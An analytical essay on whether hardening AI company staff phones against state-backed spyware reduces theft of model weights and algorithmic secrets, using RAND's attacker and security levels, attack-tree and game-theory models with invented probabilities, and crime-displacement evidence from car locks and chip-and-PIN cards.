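# Whether Hardening Staff Phones Matters When State Attackers Have Other Routes into AI Labs

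## Staff phones, AI company secrets and the attackers in question

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build AI models that foreign governments have strong reasons to want. The companies' researchers and executives carry phones that connect to company email, chat and login systems, and some governments can break into phones remotely with tools they build or buy. One response is phone hardening, which means making phones harder to break into. The usual objection to spending much on it is that a capable state could still reach the same target by other routes, such as bribing or threatening an engineer, tampering with a supplier's software, or breaking into the company's network.

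Security research gives the objection some support. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, catalogued 38 methods of stealing a model, from software flaws to bribery and armed break-in. It concluded that spending on defences against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another, since different kinds of attack can each reach the target alone. RAND also noted that states reuse their tools, so each additional operation costs far less than developing the attack did.

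But a company that vets its staff strictly and defends its network well still has a gap if a foreign service can read its researchers' phones. The dispute is about how much adding phone hardening to a company's existing defences reduces the chance of a successful theft or the damage it would do.

### What a work phone holds and reaches

An employee's phone typically carries company email, a chat app such as Slack, a calendar, and often private conversations with colleagues on Signal or WhatsApp. Encryption in these apps protects messages as they travel between phones, but not from an attacker who controls the phone, because the phone has to decrypt messages to display them.

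An attacker who controls a phone may also be able to get into other company systems. Many companies ask staff to confirm a login by tapping a prompt or entering a code from the phone, and the attacker may be able to approve the prompt or read the code. Apps also store session tokens, short pieces of data that a server accepts as proof that the user has already logged in. Someone who copies a token can sometimes open the account from another machine without a password, until the token expires or the company cancels it. How much access an attacker gains depends on the company. A login that requires a physical security key plugged into a laptop, for example, doesn't involve the phone.

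A phone's contacts, calendar and location history show who works with whom and who travels where, and private messages may show who has debts or a grievance. This information would save time for an intelligence officer looking for an engineer to recruit. It also helps attackers write convincing phishing messages, which trick readers into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that researchers suspect a Russian state-backed group of using data from an activist's iPhone in this way.

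*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 study, lists phones, laptops, headsets and meeting-room equipment as devices through which an attacker can watch or listen to sensitive work as it happens, without stealing any file. An attacker can use a phone's microphone this way even if the phone has no company account, as long as it is nearby while researchers talk.

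A phone normally doesn't hold a model or much source code, which sits on laptops and servers. But staff can open plenty of documents and chat threads about the code on their phones.

### Weights and algorithmic secrets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds a copy can run the model without its maker's safeguards. In 2024, RAND put the weights of leading models in the terabytes and expected them to grow; one terabyte is roughly 300 million pages of plain text. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), names China and Russia as likely adversaries and points out that nobody can memorise that much data or read it out over the phone. Even at the second of RAND's five levels of defence, a company keeps weights only on servers, not on local devices such as laptops. A thief therefore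 has to reach those servers and then move a very large file out of the building or across the network unnoticed. A phone can supply a login for the early part of the theft, but the thief still has to do most of the work.

Stealing a model's weights benefits the thief immediately. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, described weights as the point where costly computing power, data and research come together. Training GPT-4, by now an old model, cost an estimated $78 million. A thief avoids that cost and needs only enough computing power to run the model, plus its architecture, the basic design the weights fit into. RAND thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

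Algorithmic secrets are the methods, results and plans for building models, and many of them are small. RAND noted in 2024 that an architecture can leave a company "in the mind of an engineer". Experts at the workshop behind the 2026 study said that an idea like the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. But a complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and stealing it looks more like stealing weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how hard it is to steal, so a company cannot count on its best ideas being hard to steal.

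These secrets are very valuable to a thief who can use them. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. On that measure, a rival that obtained a year's worth of new methods would get almost three times as much out of the computers it already owned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen it before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. A thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use such a secret. Leading states tend to have all three, and a thief without them can sell the secret to someone who has them.

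Besides weights and methods, companies have messages and plans about release dates, job offers, legal worries, staff quarrels and security arrangements. Much of this passes through phones every day.

An attacker who compromises a staff phone can take algorithmic secrets or private plans directly from messages, photographs of whiteboards or recorded conversations. But compromising a phone is normally only a step towards stealing model weights.

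### Phone hardening and commercial spyware

The simplest form of hardening is to install updates promptly, because a phone without the latest fixes stays open to attacks that no longer work on updated phones. In March 2026 Apple was warning owners of iPhones with old software that their devices were open to attack, according to the German news site heise. A stronger step is Lockdown Mode, a setting on Apple devices that disables or restricts features attackers have often exploited, including most kinds of message attachment and some web functions. Companies can also limit the apps and services on a phone, for instance by keeping company email off it, which gives an attacker fewer ways in and less to read once inside.

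Apple says it knows of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device with Lockdown Mode on. That is encouraging, but Apple can only know about attacks that someone has discovered, and spyware makers work hard to avoid discovery. Phone settings also can't stop a staff member from photographing a screen for money.

Commercial spyware, which Apple calls mercenary spyware, is phone-surveillance software that private firms sell, mostly to governments. It often relies on zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Some of it uses zero-click attacks, which need no action by the phone's owner, so avoiding suspicious links doesn't protect against them. Customers generally aim it at chosen individuals. TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware* (August 2026) reports how widespread Apple's warnings have been. Anthropic's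 *Threat intelligence report September 2026* includes spyware vendors among the groups that the company caught misusing its AI models.

The market for phone attacks matters because it lets governments buy attacks they could not develop themselves. The most capable states do not depend on it. RAND expects them to hold several undisclosed flaws at a time, including some that no one else will find and report for years.

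### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

State attackers range from a single operator sending mass emails to a thousand specialists with years to work. RAND rates operations from OC1 to OC5 by their operational capacity, meaning the people, time, money and prior access behind them. Each level has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, that describes a defence good enough to stop operations of that capacity. The figures in the table are rough ceilings, and the measures in the last column concern model weights.

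| Attacker | Roughly comparable to | Example | Matching defence | One measure at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts | A second proof of identity at login |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals | Weights only on servers |
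| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A well-known criminal group, or a disgruntled employee | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates and insiders | Staff reach weights only through software that limits copying |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | An ordinary operation by a foreign intelligence agency | SL4: likely stops most such operations | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave |
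| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | One of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except for models in public use |

RAND says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but it calls the equivalent claim for SL5 only plausible, and in 2024 it judged SL5 not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, aims to give AI companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It covers research and software as well as models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep RAND's five classes of attacker but add a separate set of security levels for algorithmic secrets, since a company may reasonably protect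 its weights to level 4 and its ideas only to level 2.

The levels describe operations, and one country can run operations at several levels. RAND estimates that each of the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas only a handful of operations in the world reach OC5. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to leaked documents reported by the *Washington Post* and cited by RAND. A government might therefore use an OC4 operation against an AI company and save its OC5 effort for another target.

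An insider who steals files out of resentment, with no outside backing, belongs at OC3. If a foreign service recruits that insider, the theft becomes part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, which can support it with money, technical help and other routes of attack. The engineer in the objection is a recruited insider.

An OC4 team, with a year and $10 million, has to choose where to put its effort, and a hardened phone may change that choice. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the money and can target the phone, the engineer and the supplier at once.

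### Four questions for the evidence

The objection depends partly on whether attackers switch routes when one becomes harder, which security researchers call substitution and criminologists call displacement. If every operation that fails on a phone then succeeds by another route, hardening gains the company nothing except perhaps time. Hardening does help, even against a state, if some operations shrink or stop.

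Hardening phones may still matter if the other routes are more expensive or riskier for the attacker. Recruiting an engineer, for example, means approaching someone who may go straight to the company or the police. This method is noisy, meaning that the victim, a supplier or the authorities are more likely to notice it. Pushing a state from a quiet method to a noisy one could be worthwhile even if the state never gives up.

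A phone attack can be an enabling attack, one that makes another route easier. For example, a recruiter could learn from private messages on a hacked phone which engineer is in debt. In such cases, protecting phones also makes bribery harder, so the objection's comparison, which treats hacking a phone and recruiting an engineer as alternatives, no longer holds.

Hardening staff phones uses money and staff patience that could go to other security measures. Lockdown Mode is free, but it makes a phone more awkward to use, and employees will put up with only so many restrictions before they look for ways around them. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong security is necessary against the most capable attackers and that it is expensive. They disagreed about whether the benefit justifies the cost in a particular company, and the same question applies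 to phones.

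## What theory says about closing one of several routes

An attacker can often choose between a staff phone, a bribed engineer and a compromised supplier. But sometimes the attacker needs two or three of them in sequence, and then losing any one stops the theft.

An attack tree is a diagram that separates alternative routes to a goal from steps that are all required. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, uses the example of a safe. Opening the safe is the goal at the top, and the ways of doing it branch out below. Branches joined by OR are alternatives: the thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. Branches joined by AND are steps the thief must all complete. To overhear the combination, for instance, the thief must listen in and also get the owner to say it aloud. If each branch has a price, an OR goal costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND goal costs the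 sum of its steps.

Schneier then used the tree to test a countermeasure. The cheapest way into the safe without special equipment was to bribe the person who knew the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cheapest such attack costs $60,000, because threatening the person is now cheaper than bribing them. Raising the bribe by $60,000 therefore raises the cost of the theft by only $40,000.

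In an attack tree for an AI company's model weights, the phone, the insider, the supplier and the network are alternative routes joined by an OR node near the top. Each route also has AND steps beneath it, because a thief who gets in must still find the weights and move them out. The tree for algorithmic secrets is flatter, because compromising a phone can be enough to obtain them.

### Weakest links and total effort

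Economists drew a similar distinction for public goods, which are benefits a whole group shares, such as a flood wall. They had usually assumed that the group gets the sum of its members' contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, worked out two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only the smallest contribution, as with a chain in which each person looks after one link. Under the best-shot rule, it gets only the largest. Groups tend to provide too little of a public good, and Hirshleifer showed that this shortfall is milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule.

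Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer systems that several people keep running. A city wall's defence depends on total effort if the wall is as strong as its builders' combined work, and on the weakest link if the enemy can climb over at the lowest point. Varian assumed that each person weighs the cost of effort against their own benefit. Under total effort, the person with the most to gain per unit of cost does all the work and the others free-ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the least to gain sets the level for everyone, because nobody benefits from building higher than the lowest stretch. Adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable.

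Staff phones are like the wall with a low point. If ten researchers have the same plans on their phones, an attacker needs to compromise only one, so hardening nine does little against an attacker who can find the tenth. The company can require the same settings for everyone who has the plans, or give the plans to fewer people.

The routes into the company also form a weakest-link system, which is why RAND warns about gaps in defence. Schneier made the same point about people who worry about the length of an encryption key when a spy could record their typing. He compared this to planting one enormous stake and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower fence all the way round would protect more.

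If security depended only on the weakest link, far more internet users would be harmed than actually are. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a paper by Microsoft researchers, attributes this gap to the difference between attacking one person and attacking millions. The name of someone's dog might open their bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost more than the accounts would yield. Attackers working at that scale face the combined effort of all their potential victims. This is much less reassuring for an AI company that a foreign intelligence service has singled out than for the general public.

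### One route or all four

Suppose a state has four routes to a particular set of secrets. Its chances of success, all invented, are 0.30 by phone, 0.25 through an insider, 0.20 through a supplier and 0.15 through the network. Hardening staff phones cuts the chance by phone to 0.10.

An attacker who knows these figures and can make only one attempt takes the route most likely to succeed. That is the phone before hardening, with a chance of 0.30, and the insider afterwards, with a chance of 0.25. Hardening lowers the phone route's chance of success by 0.20, but it lowers the overall chance by only 0.05 because the attacker substitutes the insider for the phone.

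An attacker with enough people to try all four routes fails only if every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance of this is 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.85, or 0.36, so the attacker has a 0.64 chance of succeeding. Hardening phones raises the chance that the phone attempt fails from 0.70 to 0.90. The attacker's chance of success then falls to 0.54, which is still better than even. This reduction of 0.10 is twice the reduction for an attacker with one attempt. The other three attempts all fail in about half of campaigns, and the theft then depends on the phone.

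The gain from hardening phones against the one-attempt attacker also depends on what else the company has done. Suppose it brings the insider, supplier and network routes down to 0.10 and leaves its phones alone. The attacker still has a 0.30 chance through the phones, so the other three measures have not reduced it. Hardening the phones at that point cuts the chance from 0.30 to 0.10. If the company instead always hardens the weakest remaining route first, each of the four measures cuts the chance by 0.05. Hardening phones may therefore gain little today and still be necessary for later measures to have any effect.

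The iterated weakest link model turns this sequence into a game with many rounds. In each round the defender chooses which threats to protect against, and the attacker then uses whichever open route costs least. Because only the attacker knows what every route costs, it can be rational for the defender to wait, see which route attackers use and then close it, instead of paying in advance to close routes that nobody would have used.

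A firm that loses a little money in each round can afford to learn this way. An AI company can't get its weights back after one theft, and it learns nothing from a theft it doesn't notice. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to include a better option, which is to look for weaknesses while the software is still in development. This reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. A company gets a similar benefit by paying specialists to attack its phones and test its staff, since it can find the weakest link without waiting for a spy to use it.

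Some links will stay weak for a long time whatever the company decides. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years. Phone settings can be changed much faster. With the invented figures, a company that had dealt with phones and insiders but not suppliers would stay at 0.20 against the one-attempt attacker until it finished the supplier work.

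### Attackers who choose their target

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), a report funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, models a defender who spreads protection over several targets and an attacker who observes the result and attacks only one. The attacker multiplies each target's chance of success by the value of the prize and picks the highest product. The defender doesn't know what the attacker values, and the defender's loss may differ from the attacker's gain. The targets may be different cities or, as Bier notes, different kinds of attack on one target, so the model can describe an attacker choosing between a phone and an engineer. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) published the underlying mathematics under the same title.

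In this model, protecting one target makes an attack on the others more likely, and a target can be "too secure". Suppose a spy values the secrets at 100 by either route. The phone is then worth 0.30 × 100 = 30 to the spy and the insider is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25, so the spy uses the phone. Suppose also that the company loses 40 if the theft happens by phone but 100 if it happens through an insider, because an insider can sabotage systems as well as copy files. Before hardening, the company's expected loss is 0.30 × 40 = 12. Hardening the phone sends the spy to the insider, which lowers the chance of theft from 30% to 25% but raises the expected loss to 0.25 × 100 = 25.

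Hardening can backfire like this only if the two sides value the thefts differently. If they valued every theft alike, an attacker who switched routes would always end up with an option worse for the attacker and so better for the company. Whether phone hardening could backfire in practice depends on whether a recruited engineer does more damage than spyware. That is plausible for model weights, but less so for plans and messages, which are the same whoever copies them.

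Bier also considers a technology that would make any building of more than 100 storeys invulnerable. If terrorists then attacked 99-storey buildings instead, the owners of the tallest buildings would be safer, but society would have gained almost nothing. Similarly, if an AI lab hardened its phones and a spy went after a competitor instead, the lab would have good reason to pay for the phones, but a government that cares about all the labs would gain much less.

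Bier found that when each owner decides alone, the owners spend too much in total, because each is partly paying to push the risk onto the others. Bono (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Adversarial Discount* about companies that face the same hackers. He also argues, from economic reasoning rather than a proof, that these companies spend too little on sharing information about attacks, which benefits all of them.

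### When the phone opens another route

In the invented figures so far, the phone has been a direct route to the secrets. A phone attack can also enable another route by helping the spy recruit an engineer.

Suppose that an attempt to recruit an insider has a 0.25 chance of working if the spy has the phone data and a 0.15 chance if not. The spy has a 0.8 chance of getting into an ordinary phone and a 0.2 chance of getting into a hardened one. These figures are invented too, and the 0.8 is the chance of reading the phone, which is easier than stealing the secrets. The overall chance of recruiting an insider is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.23, with ordinary phones and 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.17, with hardened ones. Hardening the phones therefore cuts the insider risk by about a quarter, even if the company doesn't change how it vets or pays its engineers.

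The gain of 0.06 is how much hardening reduces the chance of reading the phone (0.6) multiplied by how much the phone data helps the recruiter (0.10). If the recruiter can learn as much from social media and conference gossip, neither the phone data nor protecting it makes a difference. If the recruiter can't do without the phone data, recruiting the engineer is no longer a way around a hardened phone. The two become AND steps, and hardening lowers the chance that both succeed from 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

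### When failure can end the campaign

An attacker who tries routes one after another risks discovery with each failure. Jürgenson and Willemson's *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations* extends attack trees to cover this kind of attacker, who chooses the order of attempts and skips some depending on earlier results.

In the invented example, once the phones are hardened, the spy's best remaining routes are an insider, with a 0.25 chance of success, and a supplier, with a 0.20 chance. If the spy tries the insider first and the supplier second, the total chance of success is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 0.40. If half of the failed approaches to an insider end the campaign because the engineer reports them, the spy can try the supplier only after the other half, and the total falls to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.325.

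If only the insider approach is noisy, a careful spy would try the supplier first and the insider last, which brings the total chance of success back to 0.40. Noise reduces that total only if all the remaining routes are noisy or if something, such as a deadline, forces the spy to use the noisy one early. If a failed attempt on either route ends the campaign half the time, the spy does best by starting with the insider, and the total is 0.325.

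Spyware on a phone can be a quiet way to begin such a campaign. Suppose the spy tries the phone first and a failed attack goes unnoticed. With two noisy routes in reserve, the spy's total chance of success is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.325, or 0.53, if phones are ordinary and 0.39 if they are hardened. If the two reserve routes were quiet, hardening would lower the total slightly less, from 0.58 to 0.46, because the spy would have better options left.

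### When hardening is worth nothing, and when it is worth much

The table uses the same invented drop in the attacker's chance of success by phone, from 0.30 to 0.10, and varies only the chance of success by one other route. It assumes that both routes are quiet and independent.

| Chance by the other route | Gain from hardening if the attacker takes only the better route | Gain from hardening if the attacker tries both |
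|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.02 |

Against an attacker who makes one attempt, hardening staff phones has no value if another route is as likely to succeed as an unprotected phone and as hard to detect. If the other route is as likely to succeed but easier to detect, the chance of theft stays at 0.30 after hardening, but the company is more likely to find out. It can then limit the damage by cancelling stolen logins, removing any insider involved and warning its government.

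If an attacker tries both routes, hardening phones still helps even when the other route is equally good. The gain is 0.20 multiplied by the chance that the other route fails, so it disappears only as the other route approaches certain success. People who object to phone hardening often assume, without saying so, that the state is certain to succeed through an insider.

Every route to model weights also ends in the same step, moving a very large file out of the company. Suppose a thief who gets in by any of the four routes has a 0.4 chance of doing this. The chance of stealing the weights is then 0.26 (0.64 × 0.4) with ordinary phones and 0.22 with hardened ones. If the company keeps ordinary phones but halves the chance of getting the file out, the figure falls to 0.13, and the company doesn't need to know which route the thief will use. RAND's SL4 limits on outgoing data work this way.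 Nothing comparable protects an idea in a chat message, because a phone that can display the message can also send it anywhere.

### How far the assumptions hold

In the arithmetic above, the insider route has a 0.25 chance of success however hard the spy tries. Bier's model also leaves out the attacker's effort, since the chance of success depends only on what the defender spends. In a later paper, also called *Choosing what to protect*, the chance depends on the resources that both sides commit to a target. If a spy agency moves its phone team's budget to recruitment and raises the insider chance from 0.25 to 0.30, the company loses its gain from hardening phones against an attacker who makes one attempt.

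Attackers also work on the defence itself. Bono models a defender and an attacker who both invest in AI tools, and the attacker's investment does two things: it makes attacks stronger and it wears down the tools that the defender has deployed. With nothing else changed, Bono's formula for the chance of a break-in is

q = q₀ / (q₀ + (1 − q₀)(1 + E))

where q₀ is the chance without any defence and E is the effect of the defence. To bring a chance of 0.30 down to 0.10, E has to be about 2.9. If the attacker halves it, the chance climbs back to 0.15. In the invented example this makes no difference to a one-attempt attacker, who would still prefer the insider, while the chance for one who tries everything goes from 0.54 to 0.57. Bono designed the formula for AI tools, but phones wear down in a similar way, as attackers study each new protection and look for flaws in it.

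An adapting attacker also changes how much a company should spend. In the standard model, by the economists Gordon and Loeb, the defender faces a fixed threat and should never spend more than about 37 per cent of the expected loss. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) lets the attacker choose its actions too. The defender's best spending was then generally substantially higher, and it jumped suddenly as the system's starting vulnerability changed. A company that slightly misjudges its vulnerability could therefore spend far too much or too little.

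**Independence.** The fall from 0.64 to 0.54 assumes that the four attempts are independent. In a real company they are connected. A stolen password and a bribed engineer, for example, are both more likely to work if nobody watches the servers. If the attempts are so closely linked that whenever a less promising one succeeds, every more promising one would have succeeded too, then trying all four adds nothing to trying the best, and hardening takes the chance from 0.30 to 0.25. At the opposite extreme, where no two attempts would ever both succeed, the chances add up to 0.90 before hardening and 0.70 after. The same phone measure can therefore reduce the attacker's chance of success by as little as 0.05 or as much as 0.20, depending on the links between routes. Poor monitoring and careless management probably weaken several routes at once, so the lower part of that range seems more realistic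 to me, though nobody has measured it.

**Full information.** The attacker switches to the insider, with a 0.25 chance of success, because he knows the phones are hardened. An attacker who doesn't know still tries the phone and succeeds with a chance of 0.10, so the company gains the full 0.20. Bier nevertheless found that a defender generally does better by announcing its defences, because the announcement steers attackers towards less damaging targets or deters them. That holds for a defender who has allocated protection well, but one who has protected the wrong things may prefer to keep quiet.

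Bier also lists conditions that favour secrecy, such as when protection comes in whole units and there are too few to cover every target, as with air marshals on flights, or when the attacker doesn't know where the valuable material is. Both could apply to an AI company, where a spy may not know whose phone holds the important plans or which staff use Lockdown Mode. The company can't keep this secret for ever, but finding it out takes a spy time and may leave traces.

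The defender may be unable to predict the attacker either. *Attack and Interception in Networks* (Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta, 2021) models an attacker who chooses both a target and a path to it, while each point on the network chooses its own level of protection. In equilibrium the attacker picks at random among several options, unless one target is worth far more than the rest. An attacker who chooses routes at random will sometimes try the phone even when another route looks slightly better, so protecting phones keeps some value. If the model weights are worth far more than anything else the company owns, the attacker has less reason to vary the target.

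In Varian's paper, a defender and an attacker each decide how much effort to make by comparing its cost with the value of winning. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make as much effort as it can and the attacker keeps attacking. A state that wants a leading AI model badly enough, and already has spies on salary, is likely to have the lower ratio, in which case no affordable amount of phone protection would make it give up.

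Even a rich state can use its people elsewhere, though. Bier gives the attacker an opportunity cost, which covers the money spent, the risk of retaliation and the value of attacking someone else instead. If the spy values the secrets at 100, the phone route is worth 30 and the insider route 25. With an opportunity cost of 10, the spy attacks either way, and hardening lowers the chance of theft from 0.30 to 0.25. At 27, the spy attacks only if the phones are not hardened, so hardening lowers the chance from 0.30 to zero. At 35, the spy never attacks and hardening changes nothing. Phone hardening therefore helps most against an attacker who is only just willing to try. An OC4 team with many other possible targets might fit that description, but an OC5 operation against a top-priority company almost certainly would not.

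The company is worse off if a spy can keep trying. If each attempt to recruit an engineer independently has a 0.25 chance of success and failure has no consequences, a spy who approaches ten engineers has a 0.94 chance of recruiting at least one. Adding a phone attack raises the spy's overall chance of success to 0.96 with ordinary phones and 0.95 with hardened ones, so hardening has almost no value.

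The result changes if half of the failed approaches end the campaign. However many engineers the spy is prepared to approach, the total chance of success can't rise above 0.25 / (1 − 0.75 × 0.5), or 0.40. A quiet phone attack at the start would raise it to 0.58 with ordinary phones and 0.46 with hardened ones, so hardening would lower the spy's chance by 0.12. A state with unlimited money can still lose its chance when someone reports it, and in that case the number of attempts it can make before discovery matters more than the number it can pay for.

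A company can improve its odds of noticing by connecting the warnings from different routes. Bono compares how much an extra unit of attack and an extra unit of defence change the chance of a break-in. If the ratio R is above 1, the attacker's extra unit has the larger effect. For a company with N routes to watch and a fixed capacity to process warnings, before either side has invested in AI tools,

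R = k × N / (1 + γ(N − 1))

where k is the ratio for a company with one route, and γ runs from 0, when warnings on one route are no help on the others, to 1, when they help fully. Take four routes and an invented k of 0.5. With no connection between warnings R is 2, which favours the attacker. With half the possible connection it is 0.8, and with full connection it is 0.5, the same as for a company with a single route. In practice this means that a suspicious crash on a researcher's phone should prompt the security team to check that researcher's logins and ask whether anyone has approached them.

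Bono expects a state with a great deal at stake to simplify its attack rather than give up. Campaigns that use several routes at once leave connected traces, so the state falls back on single-route methods, which are less powerful but harder to spot. Connected warnings also don't help against the first stage of a supply-chain attack, when the compromise reaches the company automatically through a supplier. The company can detect only what the attacker does afterwards.

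## What attackers did in other fields when one route was closed

Many real offenders give up when one route is closed, whereas the spy in the invented figures always moves to the next best route once the company hardens its phones. Criminologists have studied the question for decades, because the usual objection to a new lock or street light is that burglars will just go next door.

The criminologists Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing a place or product to make crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. Of these, 102 gave some evidence on whether crime had moved, with 574 observations in total. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently recorded whether each observation was consistent with displacement, in which crime moves, or with diffusion of benefits,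 in which crime against targets the measure didn't cover also falls. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the observations and diffusion in 27 per cent. The Center adds that where crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the original reduction.

The Center recommends treating these percentages as a general guide. The method counts a large shift the same as a slight one, and a single evaluation can supply many observations. An evaluator who looks only at neighbouring streets will also miss a burglar who has switched to fraud. Still, the review's findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that offenders always find another way. The records on cars, bank cards and airliners help explain why offenders found one in some cases and not in others.

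### Locks on every car or only on new ones

A steering column lock stops a thief from driving a car away without the key. West Germany made anti-theft devices compulsory on new cars and all but the slowest motorcycles from July 1961, and owners of older vehicles had until the end of June 1962 to comply. The manufacturers all chose the steering lock. Britain followed with a voluntary agreement that covered only new cars, starting with new models in 1970 and extending to every new car in 1971.

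Webb's *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* reports that German police recorded 20 per cent fewer vehicle thefts in 1963, the first full year with locks on every car, than in 1960. Thefts per registered vehicle fell for about six years and then held steady through the 1970s. An earlier British study had reported a 63 per cent fall in German car thefts, but Webb explains that this was an error, because the police figures included motorcycles before 1963 and excluded them afterwards.

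Some German thieves probably switched to mopeds and motorcycles. Thefts of these grew until they outnumbered car thefts in 1973, and by 1980 they made up 70 per cent of all vehicle thefts. Slow mopeds were exempt from the lock rule, so thieves may have moved from locked cars to unlocked mopeds. Or the locks may have worked badly on two-wheelers, which a thief can lift and wheel away. When a helmet law cut motorcycle theft in the 1980s, car theft did not rise again. Webb takes this as support for the idea that suddenly protecting every car had destroyed a culture of car theft among young people.

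*Steering Column Locks and Car Theft* (Mayhew, Clarke and Hough, 1980) used London data to examine whether steering locks reduced car theft or merely moved it. The locks protected new cars, which fell from 20.9 per cent of the stolen vehicles in the study sample to 5.1 per cent. But thieves took older cars instead, and the risk of theft for those cars nearly doubled. By 1973, only 37 per cent of London's cars had steering locks, and police in Britain recorded 42 per cent more vehicle thefts that year than in 1969.

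Vehicle theft rose more slowly as old cars left the road. Researchers had expected 81 per cent of London's cars to have steering locks by 1980, and over the decade from that year the national rate of vehicle theft rose from 169 to 204 per 10,000 vehicles. Thefts from inside vehicles doubled over the same period, from 154 to 319. Webb suspects some displacement there too, but also points to the spread of car stereos and to more victims reporting thefts. According to *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a later UK government review, steering locks checked the rise in thefts that had begun in the 1960s.

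American data look similar, though they are weaker evidence. In 1974, cars with steering locks made up 58 per cent of cars on the road and 45 per cent of stolen cars. Nobody had collected figures from before the locks, and older cars are more often parked in high-crime areas, so the locks may not explain all of the difference.

### Hardening only the executives' phones

A company that hardens only its executives' phones is in a similar position to Britain in 1973, when locks on new cars helped their owners but did little for the country as a whole. The executives are personally safer, but the company still loses its secrets if a spy reads another employee's phone.

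The researchers who develop a training method are likely to discuss it in more detail than the chief executive does, so their phones may be better targets than executives' phones for a spy seeking algorithmic secrets. Hardening executives' phones would therefore do very little to protect the method.

Executives' phones matter more for business plans, legal worries and negotiations. But every message is also on the phone of its recipient, who may be an assistant, an outside lawyer or a board member whose phone the company doesn't manage.

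If a company hardens phones by rank, a spy can also easily guess which ones are protected. The spy can find the executives' names on the company's website, just as British thieves could see roughly how old a car was before touching it. A company that can afford to protect only some phones would reveal less by choosing them according to who holds particular material. Spies who don't know which phones are hardened might then attack fewer of the unprotected ones too, much as crime prevention sometimes reduces crime beyond the targets it covers.

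West Germany's approach suggests setting a deadline for hardening every phone that holds the material in question, including contractors' phones, personal phones and old models that no longer receive updates. This is a modest task for a research group of 30 people but a large one for a company of several thousand, where a long period of partial coverage could resemble the British experience.

### Bank cards after the chip

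Fully protecting one route may achieve little if another gives the attacker nearly the same thing. British banks began introducing chip and PIN in 2004. The customer enters a secret number at the till, and the chip is much harder to copy than the magnetic stripe on older cards. Electronic Payments International reported that by 2009 losses at UK retailers had fallen 67 per cent since 2004, and fraud on lost and stolen cards had fallen 58 per cent.

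Criminals could still use a stolen card number to buy things online, by phone or by post, where there was no chip to check. Losses from this fraud rose by 243 per cent between 2001 and 2008, to £328.4 million, or 54 per cent of all card fraud, according to IT Pro's *Card-not-present fraud up 13 per cent*. Criminals also used copied British cards in countries without chip readers. American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections* points out that banks still had to put a magnetic stripe on every card, which criminals could copy. A company would make a similar mistake if it required a security key for logins but let staff who had lost the key log in with a texted code.

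The timing fits substitution, but shopping also moved online in those years, and Apacs, then the industry body for card payments, gave this as one reason for the increase. Remote purchase fraud would probably have grown even without chip and PIN. Total card fraud rose in pounds between 2004 and 2008 but fell from 0.14 to 0.12 per cent of card spending, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*.

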